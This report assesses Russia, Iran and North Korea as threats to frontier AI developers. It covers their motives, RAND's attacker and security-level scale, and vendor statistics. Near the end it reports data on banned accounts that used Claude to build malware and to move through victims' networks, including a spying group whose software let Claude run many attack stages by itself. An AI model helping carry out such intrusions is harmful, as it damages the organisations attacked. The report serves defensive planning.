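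Midnight Blizzard searched Microsoft's email to find out what the company knew about it. All three states have the same reason to read an AI developer's investigation files. They could then replace the accounts that the developer had linked to them and avoid repeating the mistakes that exposed those accounts.

A state that can rent or download models may still want to sabotage a developer. Iran or Russia might attack one that supplies an enemy's army, as Iran did when it struck Amazon's Gulf data centers. North Korea has carried out destructive attacks, but an outage at an AI company would earn it nothing unless the company paid to end it.

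Bartering stolen AI technology is the most speculative motive. North Korea already supplies Russia with weapons and soldiers. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 11, 2026* cites a Ukrainian military intelligence spokesperson as saying that North Korea had begun sending a missile unit with 120 ballistic missiles to western Russia. North Korea could also trade stolen AI technology, but there is no public evidence that it has. Russia's spies might also prefer to steal the technology themselves.

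A buyer in China might be willing to pay more. Chinese labs have worked hard to copy the abilities of American models, and they have the engineers to learn from weights. But a lab may not want to risk buying stolen weights, particularly when distillation provides some of the same benefit. The seller would also have to prove that the weights were genuine without handing them over, perhaps by letting the buyer query the model remotely.

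North Korea's interest in flaws is better documented. Google singled out Chinese and North Korean hackers for their interest in using AI to find flaws, and APT45's thousands of prompts suggest a sustained effort. Weaknesses in cryptography could be especially tempting to North Korea, which steals cryptocurrency, because wallets use cryptography to prove who owns the coins. Russia's FSB Centre 16 could use such a weakness to read newly intercepted messages. It could perhaps also read encrypted messages it has already recorded, which would stay exposed even after their senders moved to new cryptography.

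If open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones, a stolen copy of a developer's weights would lose most of its value. The developer would still have money, customers' secrets and lists of unfixed flaws, and its customers' enemies would still have a reason to shut it down.

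## How do the three states compare as threats to frontier AI developers?

Russia has the most skilled hackers of the three states, North Korea goes after technology companies most often, and Iran has been the most willing to destroy those companies' equipment. Which state a developer should worry about most depends on what it has to lose and where its computers are.

### RAND's scale of attackers

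In 2024, RAND sorted hacking operations into five operational capacity categories, from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that gives a company a good chance of stopping operations in that category. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Examples of what the matching level adds |
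|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: second factors, backups, standard security products |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: weights kept only on servers, hardware keys, outside security reviews |
| OC3: criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: very few people with access to weights, an insider-threat program |
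| OC4: routine operations by leading states | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4: isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: facilities and hardware that take years to plan |

RAND's OC3 category includes a researcher who decides to steal a model, even one working alone with little money. RAND grouped insiders with criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same. In both cases, the company has to assume that the attacker will get past its first line of defense.

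The categories describe operations, and one state can run operations in several of them. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, said that most countries can manage nothing above OC4, while a few run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Nevo compared these routine operations to a country's army and OC5 operations to its special forces.

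Even a rich state has a limited number of excellent hackers, so it saves them for a few targets. It may spend years getting into one foreign ministry while sending simple phishing emails to a thousand companies. An AI developer could face an OC2 attack from Russia one year and an OC5 attack the next, just because officials in Moscow had decided that its models mattered more.

Experts disagree most about whether anything can stop the most capable state hackers. Some told Nevo's team that standard industry practice is enough, while others said that nothing is. Nevo thinks past break-ins rule out the first view. The second is slightly overstated, because states have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

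### How others have used the scale since 2024

Most of the later work concerns the top level, SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to work out how AI developers could reach SL5 while staying productive. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of a standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, starting with the requirements that a company has to plan years in advance, such as building facilities and buying hardware. Nevo proposed a national effort to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

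*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), also extends the scale from weights to research ideas. It gives the two separate security levels, so a developer might protect its weights at level 4 and its training methods at level 2. It keeps the 2024 definitions of the five attackers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is useful only to somebody with enough chips, data and engineers, although a thief without them could sell it. Russia's AI industry could use some of what the country's spies stole, while North Korea would probably have to find a buyer.

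### Where the three states' operations fall

The placements here are inferences from the published incidents, because outsiders rarely learn how many people worked on an operation or what it cost.

The SolarWinds attack by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, was at least OC4, because the hackers spent more than a year inside the company and tested their method before using it. It may have been OC5, but only the SVR knows how many people it assigned. The SVR also got into Microsoft by guessing a password, which an OC2 hacker could have done, though getting from a test account to executives' email took more skill. The GRU's Unit 29155, whose recruits are young and poorly disciplined, probably does much of its work at OC2 or OC3.

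Iran's mass password guessing fits OC2. The attack on Stryker fits OC3, since a competent criminal gang could have done the same. UNC1549, the group that poses as recruiters and leaves backdoors unused for months, is at the upper end of OC3 and perhaps in OC4. The scale doesn't cover Iran's drones. RAND considered armed break-ins, but only as a way to steal weights.

North Korea's fake recruiters put little effort into each target, so most of their attacks are OC2. Its IT workers count as OC3 because they are insiders. The axios attack also fits OC3 because it took a small team a few weeks to deceive one programmer and prepare the malware. North Korea could run some OC4 operations, but OC5 would be difficult. RAND cited a 2015 estimate that the country spent about $400–800 million of its military budget on hacking each year, so one $1 billion operation would exceed a full year's hacking budget.

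Skilled hackers also guess passwords when that works, and keep their best tools for targets that need them, so a simple attack does not prove that the attacker is weak. The public record probably understates Russia's abilities in particular, because several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### The three states side by side

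The ratings in this table compare the three states with one another. "Low" therefore doesn't mean that a developer can ignore the danger.

| | Skill | Patience | Access to insiders | Motive: secrets | Motive: money | Motive: sabotage | Motive: reaching customers | Known contact with AI companies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | High | High | Medium | High | Low | Medium | High | Read Microsoft's email; used Claude and ChatGPT | Medium |
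| Iran | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Used Claude and ChatGPT; threatened Stargate UAE | Medium |
| North Korea | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | High | Low | High | Its malware ran in OpenAI's build pipeline; used Claude and ChatGPT | High |

The three states differ in skill. Russia altered SolarWinds' product during the build, leaving no trace in the stored source code. Iran writes good malware but has succeeded mostly against weak defenses. North Korea is very good at deceiving programmers, but its technical methods are usually simpler than Russia's.

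The three states differ in patience. Russian spies passed up thousands of possible victims to stay hidden. Iranian hackers spent more than a year in Albania's government networks, then gave up their access to cause disruption. North Korean hackers usually steal cryptocurrency soon after they get in, though the country's IT workers may keep a job for years.

North Korea rates highest for access to insiders because companies have hired many North Korean workers. Russia recruits people abroad, including saboteurs, but none of the cases here involves a Russian agent employed at a technology company. The engineers accused of taking chip secrets to Iran do not raise its rating, because prosecutors did not say that the Iranian government directed them.

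Russia rates highest of the three as a threat to developers' secrets because it has the best use for a stolen model. Iran would mainly want users' conversations, and North Korea might take research that its hackers came across.

**Money.** Of the three governments, only North Korea's relies on hackers and IT workers for income.

**Sabotage.** Iran has already struck data centers, Russia has mostly limited its destructive attacks to Ukraine and those who support it, and North Korea would rarely profit from an outage.

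All three states could use an AI developer to reach its customers. Russia has used one supplier to get into government agencies. North Korea would value a developer's app because many of the programmers who install it own cryptocurrency. Iran's MuddyWater group has at least broken into a software company with defense customers.

North Korea's malware came closest to a frontier developer's own systems, probably by accident. Confidence in the assessment is highest for North Korea because court cases, sanctions and seized laptops all point to money as the motive. It is lower for Russia because its best operations are the least likely to become public, and for Iran because the war could change its aims quickly.

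Combining the states' highest ratings into a single adversary would overstate the threat. ODNI says that cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea is limited and mostly bilateral. Russia has no obvious way to use a North Korean worker inside an American company, although the two governments' military ties make such an arrangement conceivable.

### How the ranking depends on the question

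Imagine a developer that leases a data center in the Gulf and makes the estimates below. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| State | Chance of a serious incident in a year | Cost if it happens | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 50% | $10 million | $5 million |
| Iran | 10% | $200 million | $20 million |
| Russia | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million |

Which state poses the greatest threat depends on the measure. North Korea ranks first by frequency, Russia by worst outcome, and Iran by the two multiplied together.

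The ranking also depends on the developer's situation. If the developer gave up the Gulf site, Iran's figures might fall to 2 percent and $100 million, which multiply to $2 million. Russia would then rank first and Iran last.

The product depends heavily on guesses that nobody can check. If Russia's chance of success were 3 percent instead of 1 percent, its product would be $30 million, and Russia would rank first even with the Gulf site. A theft of weights would probably stay secret, so the developer has no record it could use to tell which percentage is right.

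The product is still useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing routine losses, such as fraud by fake employees. It is a poor guide to losses that a developer might not survive or could not reverse, so the developer should consider those separately, even if the product is small.

### What the official ranking measures

ODNI's written assessment of March 2026 puts China first among cyber threats. It does not explicitly rank the others, but its language places Russia next. It says China and Russia are developing their best attack capabilities and positioning themselves in advance to use them against the United States. By contrast, it notes that Iran struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyberattacks, or to respond in kind, during their 12-day war in 2025.

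The director of national intelligence gave a slightly different order that month, telling the House intelligence committee that China and Russia together posed the most persistent and active threats (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). Gabbard also said that North Korea had probably stolen $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, which is consistent with the written assessment's minimum of $1 billion a year.

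*What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (The National Interest, 2026) argues that the assessment understates cyber risks. A more basic limitation for AI developers is that ODNI was judging threats to the whole country, including its power grid and government, so a state can rank high for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### Why two vendor figures seem to conflict

CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) attributes 47 percent of state-sponsored activity against technology companies to a North Korean group and more than 58 percent to China-linked groups. Both figures cover April 2025 to March 2026. They are easy to misread because they have different denominators, which is why they total more than 100 percent.

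The 47 percent is the share of state-sponsored "interactive intrusions", in which a person works inside the victim's systems by hand. It belongs to Famous Chollima, CrowdStrike's name for a group that gets North Korean workers hired under false identities. The 58 percent is a share of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions", and TechInformed reports that CrowdStrike left Famous Chollima out of that count because its huge volume would have skewed the data. Without that group, the shares were:

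- China: 58.5 percent
- North Korea: 22 percent
- Iran: 14.6 percent
- Russia: 4.9 percent

If both figures counted the same kind of event, it would be possible to put Famous Chollima back in. The other groups would then share the remaining 53 percent:

North Korea: 47 + (0.22 × 53) ≈ 59 percent

China: 0.585 × 53 ≈ 31 percent

Iran would have about 8 percent and Russia about 3 percent. These figures are rough because CrowdStrike may define the two kinds of intrusion differently, but leaving out one group would move China from second place to first.

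North Korea is not behind almost half of all attacks on technology companies, because criminals carried out 65 percent of the hands-on intrusions that CrowdStrike saw. Even if states were responsible for all the rest, Famous Chollima's share of the total would be:

0.47 × 35 ≈ 16 percent

The ranking without Famous Chollima may also rest on few cases. The smallest total that produces those four percentages is 41 intrusions, two of them Russian, though larger totals such as 82 fit equally well. If the total was 41, two more Russian cases would nearly double Russia's share.

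The figures are best used as a guide to how often intrusions occur. CrowdStrike's count covers hardware, chip, software and IT services companies, of which frontier AI developers are a tiny part. It also doesn't weight intrusions by harm, so a fake employee who builds web pages may count as much as a spy who reads executives' email. CrowdStrike can count only the intrusions it detects, so stealthier intruders are more likely to be undercounted.

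North Korea's lead in the frequency of incidents seems to be growing. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* found that incidents linked to North Korea rose 130 percent across all industries, compared with 38 percent for intrusions linked to China.

### Would defenses built for the strongest state cover all three?

One view is that a developer should prepare for the most capable attacker, because the same defenses will also stop weaker ones. RAND's scale supports this for the theft of weights, since each category of attacker has the abilities of those below it. Hardware that limits how fast data can leave a building also works equally well against Chinese, Russian and North Korean thieves. The higher security levels cover more than hacking, as SL3 includes protection against insiders and the SL5 taskforce also covers physical security and suppliers.

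The opposing view is that the three states differ in the kind of threat they pose, not only in capability. RAND warned that strong security against one category of attack does not protect a company from others, and its advice covers only theft. A developer could therefore fully protect its model weights from theft and still pay a North Korean programmer's salary, have its laptops erased by Iranian malware, or have a leased data center bombed.

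People are a weakness at every level of the scale. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered human intelligence, meaning the use of people to get secrets, the highest-priority threat to research ideas. Nevo gave an example of how the risk adds up. If 50 employees can copy the weights, and the company is 98 percent sure of each one, the chance that none of them leaks is:

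0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The chance of at least one leak is then 64 percent, assuming the employees decide independently. This figure applies to people who can read the full weights. SL3 addresses the risk by giving that access to very few people and having others use the model through software that does not let them copy it. This would also limit what a fake employee could copy, but the company could still end up paying one.

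The first view is right about model weights, since the obstacles that stop a top Russian or Chinese team should also stop weaker ones. But it is wrong about the company as a whole, because North Korea's wage fraud doesn't require access to anything secret and sign-in systems don't protect against missiles.

Some basic measures help against all three. RAND's SL1 already includes backups, which limit the damage from a wiper, and SL2 includes hardware keys, which defeat many of the phishing methods that Russia and Iran use. But a company that focuses only on SL5 may neglect the contractor who designs its website. The highest levels also make daily work harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protection of research ideas at levels 4 and 5 to involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

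### Is AI closing the skill gap?

If AI let mediocre hackers do expert work, the threats from Iran and North Korea would become more like Russia's, and the skill column in the comparison would matter less. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the best public data on this, from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

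Each account's risk score, from 0 to 100, was the sum of points for the user's threat profile, how much Claude contributed and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. More low- and mid-skilled users were asking for help with live operations, whereas earlier ones had mostly asked for help with preparation.

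Technical skill was a poor predictor of risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score, so skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest. The number of hacking techniques an account used was an equally weak predictor.

This is good evidence that less skilled people now ask AI for more dangerous kinds of help, but not that they succeed as often as experts. The score measures how worrying an account is, and an account can score fairly high without any known victim. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample also leaves out hackers whom Anthropic missed and those who run open-weight models. The published results include no comparison of Russian, Iranian and North Korean users.

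Most users still wanted help with work that comes before the break-in. About 69 percent used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5 percent (54 accounts) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. An attacker has to move this way to get from a researcher's laptop to a training cluster, so for most of these users, AI had not yet made the hardest part of stealing model weights a routine task.

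The account with the maximum risk score belonged to a spying group that used about 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users. Unlike those users, the group had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack by itself. Building such software takes skill and planning, which suggests that good hackers may gain from AI too. Midnight Blizzard's use of AI agents to rebuild its malware also suggests this. So Iran and North Korea could improve a great deal and still not catch up with Russia.

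In a joint warning on June 22, 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said they expected frontier AI models to transform hacking within months. The warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, says that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks.

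The warning is worth taking seriously because these agencies see attacks that the public does not. But it does not identify a state or include data, and CyberScoop noted that it does not specifically cite classified sources. It also gives company leaders familiar advice to install updates faster, replace old systems and limit access. NIST's test of the open-weight model Kimi K3 lends the forecast some support.

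Anthropic said in September that smaller operators were catching up with state-backed groups, because with AI a complex campaign takes less work and less skill, Martin reported. David Agranovich, a former US National Security Council official who now works at Google, compared AI to the spyware industry, which also sold abilities that only states used to have.

Under RAND's definitions, an OC3 operation with ten people working for four months supplies 40 person-months of labor, while an OC4 operation with 100 people working for a year supplies 1,200. AI would have to make each member of the smaller team 30 times as productive to match the larger team's output.

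AI might bring a less capable state up to OC4 level at tasks such as writing malware or sorting stolen email. It is less likely to do so for a whole operation, because it cannot supply everything else that puts a state in OC4, such as legal protection, agents abroad and the ability to intercept communications. Iran and North Korea already have some of these, so technical skill may be the main thing they lack. A developer planning an SL4 or SL5 facility should expect both to have better hackers by the time it opens.
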